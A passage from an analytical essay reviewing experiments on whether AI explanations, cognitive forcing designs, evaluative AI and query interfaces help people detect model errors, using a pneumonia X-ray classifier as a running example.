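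Participants flagged 69% of the chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact chains. If those count as false alarms, sensitivity (d') is about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. To spot a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page.

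Omissions also seem to be the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in reasoning chains from six models, and it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. Some of these may be harmless, because people often skip steps that seem obvious. Participants may have forgiven some of the planted omissions for the same reason.

Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as participants who read an intact chain of reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed the flaw gave an average rating of 1.99. So people trusted the model less when they saw a problem, and their difficulty was in noticing it. The experiment measured whether people found flaws in the reasoning, which differs from rejecting a wrong answer because a flawed chain can end in a correct verdict.

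Participants also flagged errors less often when the wording was more confident. They flagged an error in 50% of chains with hedged wording such as "might" or "perhaps", 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording, while their trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these averages are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flaw, so they appear to include the intact chains, where a flag is a mistake. Confident wording may therefore have made people less ready to flag anything, as well as worse at finding flaws.

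Telling people which flaws to look for may help, but the only evidence here comes from AI models doing the same job. The models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error, with false alarms on 20% of intact chains both times. A prompt aimed only at omissions found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the intact chains, which lowered d' from about 1.6 to 1.3. A hospital could try this on people by giving radiologists a short list of known confounders and measuring both rejection rates again.

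### Knowing what a valid reason looks like

The reader can recognise a bad reason only if she has some idea of a good one. That is easiest when she already knows the answer, which is also when she needs the AI least.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, examined this with 200 people who worked out occupations from short biographies. All participants saw an AI's prediction, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and scored the difficulty of each from the answers people gave without AI:

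difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular of the five possible occupations. The difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly, as they would be if people guessed.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have made people slightly more likely to agree. The pattern was statistically significant for agreement (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and it rests on only 14 wrong predictions. Even on easy biographies, people who saw the highlights chose the AI's wrong answers more often than they would have unaided.

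Explanations may also change what readers believe counts as a valid reason. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group worked without AI, a second saw the AI's answers, a third saw the answers with correct explanations, and a fourth saw them with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but attributed features of other styles to the building. Afterwards, participants described each style in their own words. The group with incorrect explanations scored 55% on these descriptions, significantly lower than the 62% scored by the group that saw only the AI's answers. The group with correct explanations scored 60%, which was not significantly different from the 55% after correction for multiple comparisons.

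Spitzer and colleagues also write in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone afterwards, but their evidence for this is weak. When people worked on new buildings without AI, the group that had seen incorrect explanations got 63% right, compared with 65% for those who had seen only answers and 73% for those who had seen correct explanations. Neither difference was significant, and the researchers report that their hypothesis was not supported. The worry is still reasonable for someone who learns a job alongside the system. A trainee radiologist who sees hundreds of plausible but wrong heat maps may gradually lose the standard she needs to judge them.

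### Comparing the reason with the output

Even experts, who know what a valid reason looks like, can fail to use that knowledge. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital clinicians read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 of the clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when clinicians saw a normal model with explanations. It fell by 11.3% when they saw a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not restore the lost accuracy.

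e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations highlighted the irrelevant information the biased model used, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors know that weak bones are not a sign of pneumonia. But a highlight on an image only marks a place, and the doctor has to work out what the model found there. A bright patch over the ribs could refer to the bone, the lung behind it, or nothing in particular. The result does not establish whether the clinicians overlooked, misread or discounted the highlights, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

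People may also treat an explanation as an argument for the answer and not examine the answer further. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they were right 89% of the time. When they also saw explanations, they were right 88% of the time, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

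That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions themselves, making a persuasive argument for each option, right or wrong. Better writing is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since it also makes wrong answers more persuasive. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest, as a possible reason, that most people found those errors easy to spot, which fits the later result with biographies.

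Specialists have not clearly gained more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when the system added a heat map. The second increase was not significant.

Work on language models has found a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, and varied whether each answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or with links to sources. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when a wrong answer had no explanation. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject. However,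 only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose naturally rather than being planted by the researchers, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

### Arguments for and against the answer

If one-sided explanations persuade people, an obvious remedy is to present the other side as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared two-sided explanations with the kind chatbots usually provide. Each participant judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and the participants were high school graduates who knew some science but would struggle to solve them. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned an extra $0.25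 for each correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone
- the answer and the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace
- the answer and an argument that it was correct
- the answer and arguments both for and against it.

They report accuracy and recall, which here is the share of correct answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that people rejected. The error detection rate is therefore twice the accuracy minus the recall. For reasoning traces, that gives 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%. The same calculation for every condition, with d' and the criterion (c) worked out from the two rejection rates, gives:

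| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 53.8% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 45% | 24% | 60.4% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 48% | 35% | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Argument for | 42% | 25% | 58.3% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy and almost the same d'. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The two conditions differed mainly in criterion. People who saw a trace needed more evidence before they rejected an answer, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers.

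Two-sided explanations led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than in the answer-only condition. The paper bases its claim on no other kind of explanation doing both, but summaries of the trace also did, by small margins. In a second table with slightly different figures, so did the full traces, although the gain on wrong answers was only 0.2 percentage points. The paper also suggests that traces increase false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But of the five conditions, the answer-only condition had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations.

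The experiment was also too small to give a firm answer. With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, every detection rate is based on about 100 judgements. If those judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in detection rate between two-sided explanations and the answer alone runs from −7 to +20 percentage points. For d', the improvement over the answer alone is 0.34 for two-sided explanations and 0.38 for traces, and both intervals include zero. The interval for the difference in criterion between two-sided explanations and traces also includes zero, though only just. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 47% from one of 53% would require about 950 wrong answers in each condition, or roughly 240 people judging four each. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, so the results depend heavily on a few questions.

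Earlier evidence also suggests that presenting both sides mostly changes how readily people agree with the AI. Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both agreed with it less often than people who saw only the evidence for its first choice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

A change in criterion can still be useful. Suppose the rates in the table held for a model that was wrong 10% of the time. In 1,000 answers, people with two-sided explanations would catch about eight more errors than people with traces, and reject about 75 more correct answers. Two-sided explanations would be better only if a missed error did more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. A missed error may be that harmful in a drug dose but is unlikely to be in homework.

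The experiment also gives a reason to distrust readers' own opinions of an explanation. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments after the answer was given. They rated only 57% of the actual traces as helpful. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments of the answers were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (56% compared with 67%). *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation among 86 intensive care doctors between how useful they said an explanation was and whether it had influenced their prescriptions.

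### Acting on a bad reason

A reader who has found a bad reason still has to decide what it means for the answer, and may wrongly reject a correct one. In the experiment with architectural styles, the AI's answers were always correct, so every disagreement was a false override. Participants disagreed in 12.1% of cases when they saw only the answer, 7.5% when they also saw a correct explanation, and 14.0% when the explanation was incorrect. The rate with incorrect explanations was significantly higher than with correct ones, but close to the rate with no explanation. Some participants may have noticed that the explanation was wrong and distrusted the answer, while others may have believed it and chosen the style it described.

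For the same reason, the radiologist should not reject a score just because the heat map is brightest over the scanner mark. It is safer to check the score another way, which she can do by reading the lungs again, but this takes time and is not always possible. The students in the exam experiment could not easily check the answers themselves, because the researchers had chosen problems they were unlikely to solve.

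When a question has several possible answers, a reader who rejects the AI's wrong answer still has to find the right one. On a logic question with four options, for example, three remain. Bansal and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their two-sided explanations did not raise accuracy, even though people agreed with the AI less when it was unsure.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

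One-way explanations can still work well, as they did in experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). Online workers had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. Some saw only the exit the AI had chosen. Others also saw turn-by-turn directions or a coloured line along the AI's route, and some of these lines made it obvious where the route ran through a wall.

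The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. Lines that showed the route hitting a wall reduced it, especially in the hardest mazes, and more so when the line changed colour at the wall. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference, since people could find the exit themselves. In a further experiment, a bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

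Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results in terms of costs and benefits. A simple version of the idea is that checking an explanation is worthwhile if

p × q × B > C

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, B is the benefit of catching it and C is the effort of checking. The coloured lines lowered C and the bonus raised B. A reader who has a quicker way to find the answer will use that instead, which is why explanations made no difference in easy mazes. An unfaithful explanation lowers q, so it can make checking pointless even when the check is quick. The formula also implies that as a model improves and p falls, checking becomes less worthwhile for the reader, although the remaining errors may be just as harmful.

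Mazes and biographies are hard in different ways, which may explain why the maze results seem to contradict the biography results, where explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones. A hard maze takes longer to solve, but it has one clear solution, and anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. In a hard biography, several occupations are plausible, and highlighting the word "research" doesn't show whether the person is a professor or a psychologist. Zhang and colleagues connect their findings to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations improve appropriate reliance only if they let the reader verify that the AI's answer is correct. Most feature attributions don't allow this, because they show what influenced the model but not whether its answer is right.

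The exam experiment may be a counterexample. On problems people said they could not solve, their accuracy was 59% with traces, 57% with two-sided explanations and 47% with the answer alone. If this result holds up, explanations could help people judge answers they cannot verify, perhaps because weak reasoning sounds weak even to a novice. But splitting each condition by familiarity leaves even fewer judgements to compare, and the paper does not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

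Links to sources are a more practical way to make answers easy to check. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. A source that exists and is relevant gives the reader evidence from outside the model. But chatbots have cited sources that did not support their claims, and in an earlier experiment that the researchers mention, people rarely clicked the links. A designer can make checking easier by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, but would then need to make sure the passage comes from the source and not from the model.

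### When a one-way explanation is enough

A one-way explanation is a reasonable choice for catching errors if the following conditions hold:

- The reader can check the answer against something other than the model, and the explanation makes this much quicker than starting from scratch. A box around a suspected fracture does this, because the radiologist can look inside it for the break.
- The errors that matter would be visible in the explanation. A box helps with false alarms but does nothing for a fracture that the model missed, because there is no box to look at. To catch missed fractures, someone has to read the whole image.
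- The reader knows enough to recognise a bad reason, or the explanation exposes errors that anyone could see, such as a route through a wall.
- The reader has the time and authority to reject the output, and can find the right answer after rejecting it.
- It is acceptable for the model to make the same mistake again tomorrow.

A hospital or company should also test the explanation against simpler alternatives, such as a confidence score. If the explanation doesn't help people catch more mistakes than the alternative does, it is no better as a safeguard, but people may still want it for other reasons. For example, a patient who has been refused treatment may be entitled to know why.

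The chest X-ray classifier meets some of these conditions. The radiologist can read the lungs herself, knows what pneumonia looks like and can reject the score. But the heat map does not make reading the lungs much quicker, does not warn her about pneumonias the classifier misses on unmarked images, and leaves the classifier as reliant on the mark as before. The heat map could still help the developer, who can look for the same bright corner across thousands of images. To help the radiologist, the hospital would need to get her to look at the lungs before the score influences her, or let her do more than look at the explanation.

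## Making readers judge before they accept

A designer can get the radiologist to look at the lungs first by changing when the score appears. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and asking doctors to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. The radiologist still cannot change the model, and she can get further information only if the designer has prepared it in advance.

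These designs target two biases, anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by whatever one sees first. A radiologist who reads a model's pneumonia score of 0.91 before she opens the image may look for pneumonia and find it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it.

| Design | What the reader sees, in order | Meant to counter | Added cost |
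|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first (two-step workflow) | The case; a box for her own answer; the AI's answer and explanation; a box for her final answer | Anchoring | Two decisions per case |
| Delayed advice | The case and a waiting message; the AI's answer and explanation; a box for her answer | Anchoring | The wait, even in easy cases |
| Advice on request | The case and a button; the AI's answer and explanation if she clicks; a box for her answer | Automation bias, and resistance to unwanted advice | A click, though she may always click or never click |
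| Evaluative AI | The case and a list of possible answers; evidence for and against the one she picks; the same for any others she picks; a box for her answer | Both biases | Weighing several answers with no recommendation |

### Holding back the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

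Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12. In the delayed design, the advice appeared after 30 seconds. The researchers compared the three forcing designs with two that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, the results were:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
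|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the error detection rate from 36% to 52%, but many people who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient picked another wrong one. On the full decision, including the replacement, overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without, which was not a significant difference. People with no AI did much better than either group on meals where the AI was wrong.

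Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using the forcing designs must have got fewer answers right when the AI was correct. The averages imply that the false override rate rose from about 28% to 33%. Sensitivity (d') was therefore roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, while the criterion (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People seem to have become somewhat better at recognising wrong suggestions and more willing to reject suggestions in general.

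### Who benefited, and who liked it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often were slightly lower, but those differences were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, partly because people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation is weak evidence about the designs, since trusting people may accept more wrong advice whichever design they use.

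The researchers also divided participants by Need for Cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower-scoring half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking hard and could widen the gap between them and others, but a significant result in only one half does not establish that the halves differ. Forcing also made both halves much better at finding the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The higher scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

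Later evidence on Need for Cognition is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric violence risk. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied 288 people judging loan applications and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between high and low scorers. None of them used a forcing design, so the result only suggests that the trait may matter less for ordinary explanations. A hospital would therefore have little basis for assigning radiologists to different screens by personality.

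Cognitive forcing can also use questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and had some of them answer short questions about it before they reviewed the AI's draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load, but people found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a key step changed. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse.

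### When answering first increased overreliance

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) tested the answer-first design on its own. The 298 people who completed the study imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, they read a table of facts such as grades, family background and tuition debt, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the others recorded their own before seeing it. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction.

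People who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were more likely to accept wrong predictions than people who saw it immediately, with or without explanations. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people who saw the prediction immediately accepted half of the wrong ones, people who answered first would accept about 61%. Answering first also took longer, with the whole study averaging 16.4 minutes instead of 13.8, or roughly ten more seconds per student.

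Explanations raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale when people answered before seeing the prediction, but lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 when they saw the prediction immediately. A company that tests explanations in a two-step experiment and then sells a one-step product could therefore be wrong even about whether the explanations raise trust. But the effect was small, and trust does not account for the extra overreliance, which also appeared without explanations.

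### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments measured overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, so the definition does not explain the difference. But Buçinca and colleagues' main result combines three forcing designs. They found no significant differences among the three, so it is unclear how much the answer-first version contributed.

The number of possible answers may matter more. When the AI is wrong and there are ten ingredients to choose from, someone whose first answer is also wrong will often have picked a different ingredient, and the disagreement gives them a reason to look again. If there are only two outcomes, their wrong answer always matches the AI's, so the AI seems to confirm it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), an earlier analysis of answer-first data from the same student task, found that people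 changed an answer the AI agreed with in only 0.68% of cases. Some people might have questioned the AI's answer if they had not already given the same one.

Mistakes in the meal task were also easier to see. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. The explanations in the student experiment always gave facts that fitted the prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that these could not reveal a systematic weakness in the AI. Motivation may also have mattered. Buçinca and colleagues paid top performers a bonus and excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, whereas the student experiment paid everyone the same.

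Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case became more open to the AI's view. This is hard to reconcile with their 2025 analysis, in which people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. The two papers are probably not independent evidence, because both report answer-first groups of 72 and 74 people, which suggests that they share data.

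Neither experiment involved experts. The closest study to the X-ray case is *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read images with an AI's help. According to Spillner and colleagues, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues add that experts who answer first are less likely to use the AI's advice even when the AI is more accurate, and that people who see the AI's answer first are faster and more confident. Cau and Spano, however, warn that in several studies the apparent benefits of answering first may have come from people moving closer to the AI, including when it was wrong.

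A hospital therefore cannot assume that answering first will make its radiologists more sceptical. It needs to compare how often they catch the AI's errors, and how often they wrongly override it, with and without the extra step. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 participants planned meals for people with diabetes using one of six kinds of explanation or forcing design. All of them answered each question alone first, so the experiment could not test whether doing so helped.

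### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing does not solve the basic problem, because the reader still ends up judging the machine's recommendation. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. He writes that cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking. He calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

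His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without saying which is most likely. The doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma, and sees that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at another diagnosis before deciding. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested also gave arguments for and against, but only about an answer the AI had already chosen.

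Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts often think of a likely answer quickly and then test it. In one study he cites, the trainee anaesthetists who did best settled on an idea early and looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind did not do much better than those who fixated on one idea. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though Prudence may be less appealing to someone using it forty times a night. He expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

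To build such a tool, Le and colleagues used weight of evidence, which scores how strongly one feature of a case supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis)]

A positive score supports the hypothesis and a negative score counts against it. In a test of the tool, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands and no prediction. The table counts people who couldn't see the prediction as having "rejected" it if they chose a different band, and d' and c are calculated from the average rates.

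| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| Correct predictions rejected | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| d' | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

People who saw evidence without knowing which answer it supported rejected correct and wrong predictions almost equally often, so hiding the prediction was not enough to help them tell the two apart. People who could compare all three bands did this better and took no longer than the others. But if the same rates held for a model that was wrong only 10% of the time, people comparing all three bands would reject about 21 more wrong predictions and 60 more correct ones per 1,000 than people using the ordinary design.

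A newer test was less favourable. In Benk and Miller's 2026 word-puzzle experiment, where recommendations lowered people's standard of evidence, one group explored the evidence without a recommendation. Their standard did not differ significantly from that of people with no AI. People given both a recommendation and the same kind of exploration still lowered their standard, which suggests that the recommendation must be removed to prevent this. But people who only explored evidence were no more accurate, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

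The proposal is still developing. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest building it on computational argumentation, in which a program represents claims and the reasons for and against them. Their position paper, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, sets out a research agenda.

### What the radiologist commits to first

For the X-ray classifier, an answer-first workflow could have three screens. On the first, the radiologist sees the image and the patient's history, records "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and outlines any area of lung that looks infected. The second adds the classifier's score and heat map. On the third, she enters her final diagnosis. The hospital would also have to stop the classifier from sorting her queue, because an image's place at the top would reveal the classifier's answer before she opened it. Patients with suspected pneumonia might then wait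 longer.

With delayed advice, she would have to make only one diagnosis per image, but a 30-second wait for each of forty images adds up to 20 minutes. Advice on request would be quicker, though on a busy night she might ask for it as soon as each image opened.

Answering first should help with pneumonias that the classifier misses because the image has no scanner mark. If the radiologist has already outlined a cloudy area and the classifier then gives a score of 0.2, she can see the disagreement and has her own reason to keep her answer. She would catch the error without learning what caused it.

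She is much less likely to notice the confounder when it leads the classifier to the right diagnosis. With the figures from the earlier example, her first answer would match the classifier's on 850 images in 1,000, and these would usually include the marked images of patients who have pneumonia. She sees the infection and the classifier gives 0.91, so she has little reason to examine a heat map that is brightest over the corner.

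People seem to skip explanations when the AI agrees with their first answer. In Spillner and colleagues' 2025 analysis, participants spent about half as long on the AI's answer when it matched their own. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the incorrect option. Of those who received it, all of whom had first given the same answer as the AI, 87% did not follow it. An explanation for something you already believe is easy to ignore in any setting, but the 87% figure may not apply to radiologists, because this was the easiest case in the set and the participants were not professionals.

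One possible remedy is for software to compare the outline with the heat map and flag any image where the brightest area lies outside the lung region she marked, even if the diagnoses match. The flag should go to the safety officer or the developer as a sign of a possible confounder, because the diagnosis itself may be right. None of these experiments tested this comparison, and it would fail if the heat map did not accurately show what the classifier had used.

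Evaluative AI could make the mark more obvious, but only if the tool lists it as a separate piece of evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes software that shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis of a skin image, and an X-ray version could do the same for pneumonia. If the mark raises the probability of pneumonia from 0.40 to 0.91, it multiplies the odds by about 15, a weight of evidence of about 2.7 in natural logarithms. Le and colleagues allow for a doctor who gives no importance to an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair on a skin image. A radiologist who did this with the mark would be left with a probability of 0.40.

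But if the tool can describe only features of the lungs, it may not show the mark's influence, or may attribute it to something that looks medical. Le and colleagues saw how persuasive misleading evidence can be. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and everyone who saw it chose medium, although the price was actually high.

Buçinca and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues both suggest saving the extra step for selected cases, such as those where the AI is unsure. That would mean less work for readers, but the scanner mark makes the classifier more confident, so an image with a score of 0.91 would skip the step. A hospital that cannot have radiologists answer first every time should also have them do so for a random sample of confident results, from both the portable and the fixed scanners.

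## Letting readers ask questions

A radiologist may record her own diagnosis and then see a different one from the classifier. She may want to know whether the score depends on the scanner mark, or what would have to change in the image for the classifier to give the same diagnosis as hers. A query interface lets her find out, but it doesn't change the classifier, so the next patient with a mark in the corner will get the same inflated score.

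### From a question to an answer

The simplest query interface is the what-if tool, where the reader edits the input. A dashboard offers several kinds of explanation, usually on separate tabs, and the reader opens the ones she wants. A dialogue system offers them through conversation.

For *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju built a dashboard and several chatbots for a model that predicts whether loan applicants are creditworthy. The dashboard and chatbots all used the same five explainers, programs that each examine the model and produce one kind of explanation.

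| Question | Explainer | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| How does one feature, such as income, affect creditworthiness in general? | Partial dependence plot | A curve showing how the prediction changes as that feature varies |
| Which features mattered most for this prediction? | SHAP, a feature attribution method | A chart of how strongly each feature supports or opposes the prediction |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | MACE, a counterfactual method | A description of the change |
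| What would happen with a different input? | What-if tool | The prediction for the edited application |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | Decision tree | A path of if-then tests |

A dialogue system answers a question in three steps:

1. It translates the question into a call to an explainer, including the case and any feature to vary.
2. The explainer does its calculation and returns a number, a chart or an edited case.
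3. The system puts that result into words.

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, is an early system of this kind. According to He and colleagues, most people who tried it preferred it, and they performed better with it. More recent systems use a language-model agent, a language model that can call other programs. The agent in the loan experiment used GPT-4 to choose an explainer and expand on the explainer's output.

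Each step can go wrong. If a loan officer asks whether an applicant would have been approved for a smaller loan, the system may call the method that ranks features. The answer may be accurate, but it doesn't address the question. The explainer may also misdescribe the model, as a heat map can. A language model may then add reasons that the explainer didn't identify, such as that lenders value a stable income. A chatbot with buttons and fixed wording can't misread a question or add unsupported reasons, but it can answer only the questions its designers expected.

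### Covering the scanner mark

In the earlier case, where the classifier gave a score of 0.91 and the heat map centred on the scanner mark, the radiologist might ask, "Does the mark matter?" If the system runs the heat map method again, it will only show her that the corner with the mark contributed most, which she already knows. A more useful response is to remove the mark and run the classifier again.

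The software has to put something in the mark's place. A black square is a poor choice because the classifier may react to the square itself. Copying the background from beside the mark is safer, and covering an equally large patch in another corner provides a comparison. The results might be:

| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 |
| Mark covered | 0.40 |
| Patch of the same size covered in another corner | 0.90 |

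If the hospital counts scores above 0.5 as pneumonia, covering the mark changes the prediction and covering the other corner does not. The radiologist can conclude that the prediction depends on the mark. If the score had also fallen to 0.45 when the software covered the other corner, the covering itself would be a more likely cause than the mark.

She can't conclude that the patient is free of pneumonia. The portable scanner stamps every image, so the classifier never saw a portable image without a mark during training. Its score of 0.40 for such an image may be unreliable, so she still has to read the lungs.

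She also has to suspect the mark before she can make the query, and she has no reason to suspect it when the classifier misses a pneumonia on an unmarked image.

### Editing the input

Several experiments have tested whether people make better decisions when they can edit a model's input. For the largest, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or what profession a short biography described. Some saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

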